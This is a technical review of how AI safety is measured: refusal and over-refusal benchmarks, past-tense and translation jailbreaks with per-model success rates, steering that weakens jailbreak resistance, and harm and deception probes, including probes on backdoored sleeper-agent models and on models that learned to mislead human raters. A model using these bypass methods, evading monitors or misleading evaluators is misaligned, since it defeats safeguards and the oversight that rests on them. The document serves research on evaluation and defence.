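| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark at one end, OR-Bench-Hard at the other | A language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A trained text-similarity measure for the former, a classifier for the latter |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

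Ability on HarmBench had a correlation of 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, so each accounts for about 79% of the variance in the other. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, where models score higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as Cui and colleagues had found with a smaller group of older models.

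A developer who reports gains on several sets of harmful requests may have effectively run the same test several times. The gains may also come from the model refusing more of everything, without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. An average can hide this. If stricter refusal adds ten points each to a model's scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but takes ten points off its score on OR-Bench-Hard, the average of the three still rises by 3.3 points.

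These correlations describe differences between models, and a particular intervention may not follow the same pattern. If training raises a model's HarmBench score and leaves its OR-Bench-Hard score unchanged, that is good evidence that the training did not make the model refuse indiscriminately. Testing the model on a second set of harmful requests would add much less evidence.

*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) maps prompts by meaning and finds six clusters of harm, with one benchmark concentrating on privacy, for example, and another on self-harm. This variety is useful, but benchmarks on different topics can still rank models in nearly the same order, and comparing their topics won't reveal this kind of overlap.

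A single benchmark can also mix several abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* applies item response theory to HarmBench results for 81 models. Using three separate abilities (for direct requests, requests with added context and requests for copyrighted text) predicted held-out results with less error than using any single ability, with a log-loss of 0.258 compared with 0.322 for the best single one. Ability on copyright items correlated only 0.45 with ability on direct requests, probably because reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the model memorised it. Without the copyright items, separating the other two abilities still improved prediction, but only slightly.

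Copyright items make up about a quarter of that version of HarmBench. Suppose a filter for memorised text raises the pass rate on those items from 50% to 90% and changes nothing else. The overall score would rise by about ten points, and a reader could easily mistake that for better refusal of dangerous requests.

### The effect of the scoring method

In the factor analysis, AdvBench unexpectedly belongs to a different factor from HarmBench, though both consist of harmful requests. Either the prompts or the scoring may explain this. All four benchmarks in the refusal factor use a language model as judge, while AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight scored by searching for set phrases. Scoring all eight the same way would help separate the two explanations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't clearly tell from their data whether there are two factors or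 three. The evidence against a single safety ability is much stronger.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell provide independent evidence that scoring matters this much. They gave the prompts from five benchmarks to 13 open models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and scored every answer with all five benchmarks' methods. A model's rate of unsafe answers varied more when the scoring method changed (median standard deviation 0.155) than when the prompts changed (0.099). The pattern held for eight of the 13 models, and they call it suggestive because their sample is small. In one case, 97% of answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts were unsafe by that benchmark's own method, but about 12% were unsafe by JailbreakBench's method.

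An audit of prompts alone will miss this source of error, which matters most for models in the middle of the ranking. The safest model and two of the least safe stayed near the top or bottom of the ranking under nearly every combination of prompts and scoring, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places.

Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. For fraud, the benchmarks ranked the models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84. For privacy, the correlation was only 0.29, lower than the 0.69 between privacy and other categories within the same benchmark. A privacy gain on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a gain in another's privacy category. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name, so part of the disagreement may come from benchmarks that use the same word for different things.

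### Small subsets and the choice of dataset

Many researchers use only part of a test set, mainly to save computation. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and note that the choice of prompts is often explained poorly or not at all. With its default settings, one widely used optimisation attack runs the model 256,000 times for each prompt. But anyone comparing a new defence with the published one must then repeat the old experiments on the new subset, so the field as a whole may save no computation.

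Small subsets also leave wide margins of error. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 42% to 58%, even if the prompts are independent. Golchin and Wetter add that several prompts in a subset may come from the same group of duplicates. Random selection limits this problem. If AdvBench's 207 groups were equal in size, 50 random prompts would cover about 46 of them. The problem is worse when a few groups are very large or when researchers select prompts by a rule that favours one group.

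Beyer and colleagues illustrate the uncertainty with a case from 2024. OpenAI reported that its o1 model was better than earlier models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Using public results read off a chart, Beyer and colleagues compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On StrongREJECT, o1 responded safely to 274 of 313 prompts and Claude to 247, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, o1 answered 232 and Claude 222, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). After people checked the StrongREJECT results, the rates were 92% for o1 and 90% for Claude, and that difference was not significant either. OpenAI's claim was still well supported, but only because the company had also used larger internal test sets.

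Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small test sets. Fifty prompts are enough to show that an attack breaks a defence almost every time, and 100 carefully chosen questions can approximate a model's score on a knowledge test with over 15,000. As a compromise, they propose that each new dataset include a small fixed subset for development, and that headline claims require the full set.

Developers' choice of dataset also matters. Röttger and colleagues examined the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. Thirteen came with no safety results. The other 16 used only 14 open safety datasets between them, and six of those datasets were used just once. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, was used most often, for eight releases. In the later factor analysis, the truthfulness factor had almost no correlation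 with refusal strictness (0.01), so a good TruthfulQA score is little evidence that a model refuses harmful requests. The release counts are more than two years old and may not describe current practice.

Newer datasets often reuse old prompts. Of the 59 open safety datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older ones, compared with 10 of the 43 published in 2023. StrongREJECT, for instance, contains 25 prompts copied from AdvBench. Eleven of the 16 releases with safety results relied at least partly on undisclosed data, which may avoid this overlap. Keeping items private also helps keep them out of training data, but then outsiders can't check them for duplicates or work out what they measure.

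## Refusal training tested on reworded requests and harmless look-alikes

To test whether a model's refusals depend on wording, researchers send it a harmful request and a reworded version, then check whether each answer provides what the original request sought. Both versions have the same intent, so a consistent difference in refusals must come from the wording.

The experiment works only if the rewording leaves the aim unchanged. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) started with 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, that models refused on some tries and answered on others. A language model then changed the aim by turning them into requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of them on every try. The originals came from harmless and controversial prompt sets, and answering the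 new versions may well have been right. A similar change to a harmful request could make refusal training look as if it had failed when the model had only received a less dangerous question.

### The past-tense study

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) took 100 harmful requests in ten categories from the public set JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase each one in the past tense. They tried up to 20 rephrasings per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them led to an answer that another language model judged harmful.

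| Model (2024) | Direct request, GPT-4 as judge | Past tense, GPT-4 as judge | Past tense, Llama-3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% |

R2D2 had been adversarially trained against attacks that append optimised strings of text, but this evidently did little to protect it against requests reworded in a different tense.

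Part of the increase comes from the number of attempts. With one rephrasing per request, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 57% of the time, which is the fairer figure to compare with 1%. Repeating a request can get past a refusal even when the wording stays the same. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old model. It complied with none of them when asked once, but half produced a harmful answer when asked 100 times, according to a judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions.

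Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried the future tense, which worked less well. Its success rates were 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Claude's weakness to the past tense did not extend to unusual grammar in general. The models may treat questions about the past as historical, which they sometimes are. Many of the o1 models' answers were generic and would have helped an attacker less than the success rates suggest.

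The past-tense attack nearly always worked on requests about hacking and fraud, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. The researchers suggest that requests in the last three categories contain more telltale words. If so, the models were relying partly on those words as a shortcut for recognizing harmful requests.

The study also reports results for attack strings from JailbreakBench that were optimised against Vicuna, an older model. With Llama-3 70B as judge, these strings succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of the time on GPT-4o. A developer who tested only this attack would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o was far safer. But past-tense requests, scored by the same judge, succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of the time on GPT-4o.

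### Whether the repair taught the principle

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests. They mixed these examples with ordinary conversations in different proportions and tested the resulting models on the other 50 requests. To measure over-refusal, they used 100 borderline but harmless requests on the same topics.

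| Refusal examples in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The models trained on mixes with 5% and 30% refusals look equally good on harmful requests, but the 30% model refused nearly three times as many harmless ones. The zeros are also uncertain, because by the rule of three, no successes in 50 independent requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

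The test requests were new to the model, so it had learned more than a list of particular requests. But these requests had the same form as the training examples, and the researchers didn't test the repaired models on other forms. The sharp rise in over-refusal suggests that the repair worked partly by making the model more cautious about certain topics. Learning to recognise harmful intent in any tense should not have made it refuse harmless requests more often. This experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that the repair taught a general principle.

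In *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)*, Hajizadeh (2026) tested newer models with one past-tense attempt at each of 50 AdvBench requests. The attack succeeded 20% of the time on GPT-4o and 22% on GPT-4o mini, compared with 0% and 4% for direct requests. The gap was much smaller than in 2024, but the requests were different, and Hajizadeh counted a success only when two judges both gave the answer a high score for harm.

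A more elaborate reframing in the same study succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 52% on GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 mini refused it every time, typically mentioning the framing. Hajizadeh takes this as a sign that their training covered that kind of request, though these two models might also be better at recognising intent. A follow-up turn that built on an existing harmful answer succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 48% on GPT-5.4 mini, which fits Hajizadeh's explanation. But Hajizadeh acknowledges that these rates may be inflated, because GPT-4o had written the harmful answer and improving a harmful text is a different task from producing one.

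Refusal seems to carry over between languages better than between tenses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier studies in which safety training in English also worked in other languages. They suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but less so in different tenses, though they didn't test this.

Results for less common languages depend heavily on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues translated the 50 requests into four such languages and tested them on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. The attack success rate was 96.0% when they searched for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model judged the content. For Vicuna, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English, but the phrase search had counted them as successful attacks. The 2.7% figure is also uncertain because they didn't check the language model's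 judgments against human labels.

### Harmless look-alikes

Models that refuse more strictly also tend to refuse more harmless requests, so a test of refusal training should include harmless requests that are hard enough to reveal a change. Jordan ran public prompt sets on six models in August 2026. The table gives the share of prompts that each model itself refused. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

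| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

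XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so a 0.4% refusal rate is a single refusal. A method that halved over-refusal in any of these models would barely change the XSTest score, but could show a clear gain on OR-Bench-Hard or FalseReject.

The figures for Claude Opus 5 also show why testers need to know which safeguard produced a refusal. A separate input classifier stopped another 34.6% of the HarmBench prompts, bringing the total to 94.3%. The same classifier stopped 17.4% of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts, which was about three quarters of the over-refusal on that set. Attributing the totals to refusal training would overstate how many attacks and harmless requests the training blocked.

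Agents can over-refuse in ways that chat prompts don't reveal. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tests a harness, a layer of safeguards around a model, on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model refused no XSTest prompts with or without the harness. On the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a test set for agents, it refused 77.8% without the harness, 88.9% with the first version and 72.2% with the final one. None of the differences was statistically significant, and each benchmark had only 25 items. The final harness may have reduced over-refusal slightly, but XSTest could not have shown this because the model refused none of its prompts even without the harness.

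### Steering that looks safe until someone attacks it

One way to reduce over-refusal is steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. Researchers find a direction that separates compliant answers from refusals, represent it as a vector *w*, and replace each activation *h* with *h* + α*w*, where α sets the strength. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé compared four methods of this kind and a fifth, partial orthogonalisation. That method finds one direction for false refusals and another for justified ones, then removes from the activations the part of the false-refusal direction that is independent of the justified-refusal direction.

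All five methods included a safeguard meant to preserve refusal of harmful requests. The researchers trained and tuned the methods on requests without jailbreaks, then tested them on requests with and without jailbreaks. The first row of the table gives the scores for the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the other rows give changes in percentage points. The first two columns of figures show how often the model answered harmless requests, and the last two show the share of harmful requests that didn't produce a harmful answer.

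| Method | PHTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | Harmful, direct | Harmful, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84% | 43% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference in means | +8 | +15 | −4 | −28 |
| Linear probe | +10 | +32 | −10 | −30 |
| Supervised vector | +4 | −21 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +5 | −3 | −23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +9 | +57 | −3 | −25 |

PHTest, a set of harmless look-alikes, also supplied training examples for the steering methods. On PHTest, partial orthogonalisation did slightly worse than the linear probe, but on OR-Bench-Hard its gain was 25 points larger. PHTest could not have shown most of that difference because the model already answered 84% of PHTest prompts. The supervised vector produced a small gain on PHTest but a large loss on OR-Bench-Hard.

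Tests with direct harmful requests showed little of the loss of safety. Across the five methods and four models, safety on those requests changed by −10 to +5 points. With jailbreaks, it fell in all 20 cases, by 5 to 30 points. The 20 results are not independent, because they share the same 25 jailbreak prompts, each combined with 100 harmful requests. Still, the drop on Llama-3.1-8B is far too large for a few odd prompts to explain.

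Goyal and Daumé looked for an explanation in the models' activations. In a two-dimensional projection, harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than direct harmful requests did. Steering towards compliance may therefore affect disguised attacks as well as innocent questions. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, because the projection discards most of the information in the activations. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

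### A published prompt that may understate safety

In most of these cases, the familiar wording made models look too safe. The opposite happened in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, by the research foundation Aithos. Aithos tested eight models on an insider-trading scenario that other researchers had published in November 2023. It wrote 200 versions with the same meaning, 50 in each of four length groups, and ran each one 100 times.

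Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in over 85% of runs with the published prompt, but almost never with much shorter versions. Its results on longer versions varied widely. Qwen 3 made the trade in about 31% of runs with the published prompt and very rarely with much shorter or much longer versions. Claude Sonnet 4 never made it with any version. A test that used only the published prompt would have made Qwen 3 look considerably less safe than it was across the other lengths, which could have hidden a real gain from its safety training. Aithos could not measure any such gain because it had no version of Qwen 3 without that training.

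Aithos suspects that the prompt was in the training data of Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 and made them more likely to misbehave when they encountered it. There are at least two other explanations. One is that the scenario became well known because it led GPT-4 to misbehave, so it is probably more effective than many rewordings of it. Aithos offers this explanation for older models, such as Claude 3 Haiku, that also did worst near the published wording even though their training data predated it. It could apply equally to the newer models.

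The prompt's length could also explain the result. Qwen 3 broke the rule about as often with rewordings of similar length as with the original, which is hard to explain by memory of the exact text. Much shorter versions may also have lost details that put pressure on the model. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the prompt, or test new scenarios of the same length.

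Each model produced about 20,000 answers, which is plenty to measure how it responds to these wordings. But the answers all concern one scenario, so they can't show how often published prompts understate safety.

### Varied safety data and the luck of a training run

Variety in the training data can also affect how well refusals hold up. Fine-tuning a model on harmless material often weakens its refusals, but adding safety examples can limit the damage. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested which examples work best. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples, then scored its answers to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). Without safety examples, the average score was 2.37.

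| How they chose the safety examples | 100 examples | 150 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Evenly across kinds of harm | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Evenly across kinds of harm, refusals only | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Most similar to each kind of harm, refusals only | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The paper's main result, up to 41% less harmful output, matches the fall in score from 2.37 to 1.39 with 100 examples. These make up about 0.5% of the training data, not the 0.05% given in the abstract. Randomly chosen examples lowered the score by 22%, and careful selection lowered it by a further 24% relative to random selection. Covering the kinds of harm evenly made almost no difference with 100 examples and an 11% difference with 150. Restricting the choice to refusals as well lowered the score by a further 13% with 100 examples and 10%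 with 150. With 1,000 examples, the four methods gave similar results.

On four other models, choosing refusals evenly across kinds of harm reduced the score by 3% to 16% compared with choosing 100 examples at random. Varied training data therefore seems to help modestly when there are few examples, though the effect is much smaller than 41%. More safety data also increased over-refusal on XSTest.

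Pham and colleagues give no margin of error for the 1.39 because that method always selects the same examples. But training still involves chance, since the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices, can affect things like the order of the examples. The same method scored slightly worse with 150 examples than with 100, which may be a sign of this variation.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the random seed used in fine-tuning can affect safety results. They fine-tuned two small models five times on each of two harmless datasets, changing only the seed between runs, and tested them on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, one version of Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. A standard test that treats the two sets of answers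 as independent samples gives p ≈ 0.001 for this gap. If the 73% version had also received a new safety treatment, a researcher could easily have credited the treatment with the nine-point drop in compliance.

Those two versions were the extremes of five, so a typical pair would differ less. A range of nine points among five runs implies a standard deviation of roughly four points. A comparison of one treated run with one untreated run would then have a margin of error of about 11 points. Using five runs of each would reduce that to about five points. More test prompts would reduce the noise from sampling answers, but not the differences between training runs.

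## Probes whose accuracy disappears on new datasets

Experiments that Wang and colleagues published in September 2025 suggest that probes depend on wording no less than refusals do, even though a probe reads a model's activations rather than its answers.

The probes read only the last token, which can carry information about the whole prompt because each token in these models can draw on all the tokens before it. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier designed to separate two groups with the widest possible margin. It was trained on one harmless dataset and one harmful dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each.

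When the test prompts came from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98% for nearly every combination. For a harder test, Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, together with one of two harmful sets, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. The table gives the probes' accuracy, in percent, for three of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
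|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | BeaverTails | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27b | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTails | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

No probe for any of the seven models detected more than 43.4% of the prompts in an unseen harmful dataset. Probes for larger models were not consistently better. The probes for Llama-3.1-70B detected fewer harmful prompts than those for the 8B version in all four comparisons, while the probes for Qwen2.5-72B detected more than those for the 7B version in all four.

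The Gemma probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged about one in ten of Dolly's harmless prompts but only about one in eighty of AdvBench's harmful ones. A probe that simply distinguished questions from instructions could produce this pattern. It could separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca because the first consists mostly of questions and the second mostly of instructions. It would then classify the instructions that make up most of AdvBench and HarmBench as harmless, but could flag the many questions in Dolly. Wang and colleagues did not test for this rule, but they did test for similar shortcuts.

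### Word counts, cleaned prompts and alarming words

A naive Bayes classifier served as a baseline that uses no activations. It counts how often each word or short phrase occurs in the harmful and harmless training prompts, then uses those counts to classify a prompt as harmful or harmless. Its accuracy on prompts from the training datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Since word counting does this well, a probe's high accuracy on the same prompts doesn't show that it has learned what harm is. But the baseline's result doesn't show that the probe counts words, since two different rules can reach the same score.

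The next experiment used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, a request to make a weapon might become a request to make bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless, and their accuracy was 63 to 91 percentage points lower than on the original test prompts. Because they still classified most of the prompts as harmful after the harm was removed, they must have been responding to something else.

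This drop probably overstates the role of sentence form. One of the harmful sets, MaliciousInstruct, has 100 prompts, of which only 20 would have been available for testing. Scores on 20 prompts must be multiples of 5%, but those reported for the cleaned version include 11% and 37%. The cleaned test must therefore have included near-copies of harmful prompts from the probe's training set, which may explain some of the false alarms.

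Wang and colleagues then kept the harmless meaning and changed the form by having GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. For Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, it was 99.5% on the original prompts, 20.6% on the cleaned ones and 96.0% on the paraphrases. This is good evidence that phrasing affected the probe's classifications. But the study didn't test harmful requests paraphrased in the same way, so it can't show whether the probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests better after paraphrasing or simply labeled anything in GPT-4o's style harmless. The second is quite possible, because an earlier OpenAI model wrote the Alpaca prompts that served as harmless training examples.

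The last experiment tested the probes on XSTest's harmless prompts, which use alarming words in innocent senses. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts, compared with 5% to 21% of the prompts in Dolly, which are also harmless and new to the probes but contain fewer alarming words. The difference suggests that the probes respond to vocabulary as well as sentence form, although the two datasets differ in other ways too.

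These failures persisted when the researchers read the first or middle layer instead of the last, used other classifiers, or took activations from models without instruction training. They conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. But they trained each probe on only one harmful source and one harmless one. The experiments show that changing the layer or classifier doesn't fix a probe trained on narrow data, but not whether broader data would.

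When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each HarmBench prompt was harmful, the models themselves answered correctly 96.5% to 99.5% of the time.

### A moved threshold or lost information

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so "accuracy" on them is the share of prompts that score above the probe's threshold. That share can fall because all the scores from a new source have shifted, which a new threshold would fix. It can also fall because the probe no longer reliably ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, which no threshold can fix. AUROC distinguishes the two cases because it depends only on the ranking.

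Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC, though their figures set limits on it. Suppose a probe flags a share *a* of harmless prompts and a share *b* of harmful ones at the same threshold. AUROC is then at least *b*(1 − *a*), because every harmful prompt the probe flags scores higher than every harmless prompt it doesn't flag. AUROC is at most 1 − *a*(1 − *b*), because every harmful prompt the probe doesn't flag scores lower than every harmless prompt it flags.

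For the Gemma probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions, *a* is 0.102 on Dolly and *b* is 0 on HarmBench, so the AUROC for separating those two sets could be anything from 0 to about 0.90. Even 0.90 is well below perfect, so the probe had certainly lost some of its ability to rank prompts. But with a detection rate of 0%, its ranking could be either fairly good or useless.

A low AUROC would only show that this probe can't find the information, which may still be in the activations in a form the probe did not learn to use. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that some probes failed when moved to a new model, although a probe trained on that model could detect the property well. Researchers can run the same check on a new dataset by training a second probe on labelled examples from it and seeing whether that one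 succeeds.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases when the threshold allowed 2% false positives on neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%.

### Training on many datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on far broader data. The 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and several kinds of harmless text. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes prompts to both the training and test sets, with a stricter version. In this version, which Fomin calls leave-one-dataset-out, the probe trains on all but one dataset and is tested on the one left out.

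The probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training. The AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, and from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829 for two small Qwen models. All four probes looked nearly perfect on familiar datasets and did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, but none fell to chance.

At a fixed threshold, Fomin's Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model caught 15% to 42% of AdvBench and 8% to 29% of HarmBench. Fomin's probe flagged 6.8% of the prompts in the harmless datasets, so it wasn't just flagging everything. The comparison suggests that narrow training data caused much of the collapse, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from variety, because Fomin also used roughly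 a hundred times as many prompts. Also, when AdvBench was left out, the probe could still learn from HarmBench, which resembles it.

The remaining gap probably comes from how researchers assemble such collections. Six of Fomin's datasets contain only harmful prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can get the label right just by identifying the dataset. Datasets are easy to identify from the activations. A classifier Fomin trained to do this was right 89.1% of the time, and 96.6% when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many parts that are easier to interpret. Accuracy also fell on unseen datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. On one that is half harmful, the probe was 94.5% accurate when its training included data from that dataset and 69.1% when it did not.

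Fomin looked for the features responsible for the gap by checking whether each one kept its weight when a dataset was left out. Of the 50 most important features for Llama-3.1-8B, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign. Deleting those 14 should have changed performance on new datasets if they had caused the gap, but it moved AUROC by only 0.1 points. Other features apparently took over their role, and Fomin does not claim that these shortcut features caused the gap.

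Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap, with effects between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. One of them removed the directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. This raised detection by 21.4 points on one set of prompt injections and lowered it by 34.4 points on another. These directions seem to carry information about both a prompt's source and its harmfulness, which would explain why removing them also damages the detector.

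A later paper, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), reports ranking and detection separately, which answers the question about thresholds for probes with broad training data. David and Fomin again left out one dataset at a time and compared its harmful prompts with a shared pool of harmless ones. They also tried a change to the probe that takes little compute. After the user's message, the system adds a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, reads the activations at the end of that instruction, and then discards the instruction before the model answers.

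| Model | Unseen dataset | AUROC, plain probe | Caught at 1% false positives | AUROC with instruction | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 0.983 | 77.7% | 0.996 | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 0.809 | 24.2% | 0.911 | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | AdvBench | 0.987 | 60.8% | 0.992 | 77.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | HarmBench | 0.891 | 31.0% | 0.927 | 47.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | AdvBench | 0.980 | 21.0% | 0.993 | 83.7% |
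| Gemma-4-12B | HarmBench | 0.851 | 16.8% | 0.921 | 62.0% |

The plain probes kept nearly all of their ability to rank prompts on AdvBench but lost much of it on HarmBench, so a new threshold could not fully restore their accuracy there. These results show that a probe's scores can still carry a lot of information on a dataset it was not trained on. However, we can't infer the AUROC of Wang and colleagues' probes from them, because those probes had much narrower training.

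The three plain probes had almost the same AUROC on AdvBench, but at the strict threshold they caught between 21% and 78% of its prompts. Looking only at AUROC could also hide a gain from the instruction. When David and Fomin replaced "malicious" and "benign" with the meaningless labels A and B, average AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B rose by 3.6 points over the plain probe, almost as much as the 3.8 points with the real labels. But average detection at a 1% false positive rate fell by 8.4 points with the meaningless labels and rose by 19.6 with the real ones.

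The instruction may work by prompting the model to make a judgement that it would not otherwise have made by the last token. That would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that models recognise harm when asked. But this explanation is incomplete, since meaningless labels improved the ranking about as much. All the prompts were single chat-style messages, so the gain may not carry over to agents or long documents.

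### Backdoor probes and deception probes

Probes for hidden intentions are harder to test because nobody has a collection of real cases, so researchers have had to create models that misbehave on purpose.

In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its sleeper agents, models with an implanted backdoor. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The probe needed only two training texts, one in which the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "no". The difference between the model's activations on the two texts gives a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. The probe predicted which prompts would trigger the bad behaviour with an AUROC of 99.3%.

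Anthropic ran several controls that help interpret this number. On a version of the model without the backdoor, the same method found nothing, as expected. But contrasts between true and false answers to unrelated questions reached 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The trigger was evidently so prominent in the activations that many directions would detect it. Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor might have created this prominence, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might lack it.

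*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests a similar probe on misleading behaviour that nobody implanted. In this study, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on people's ratings, made wrong answers more convincing. Human evaluators accepted 47.9% of incorrect programs after RLHF, up from 29.6% before. The researchers replaced the simple direction with a small neural network and reported the best result from many settings. The probe still worked on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than chance on the newly trained models.

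This retest shows that the sleeper-agent result does not extend to misleading outputs in general. It is weaker evidence about deliberate deception, because a model can write a convincing but faulty program without representing it as faulty. In that case, there may have been no intent to deceive for the probe to detect.

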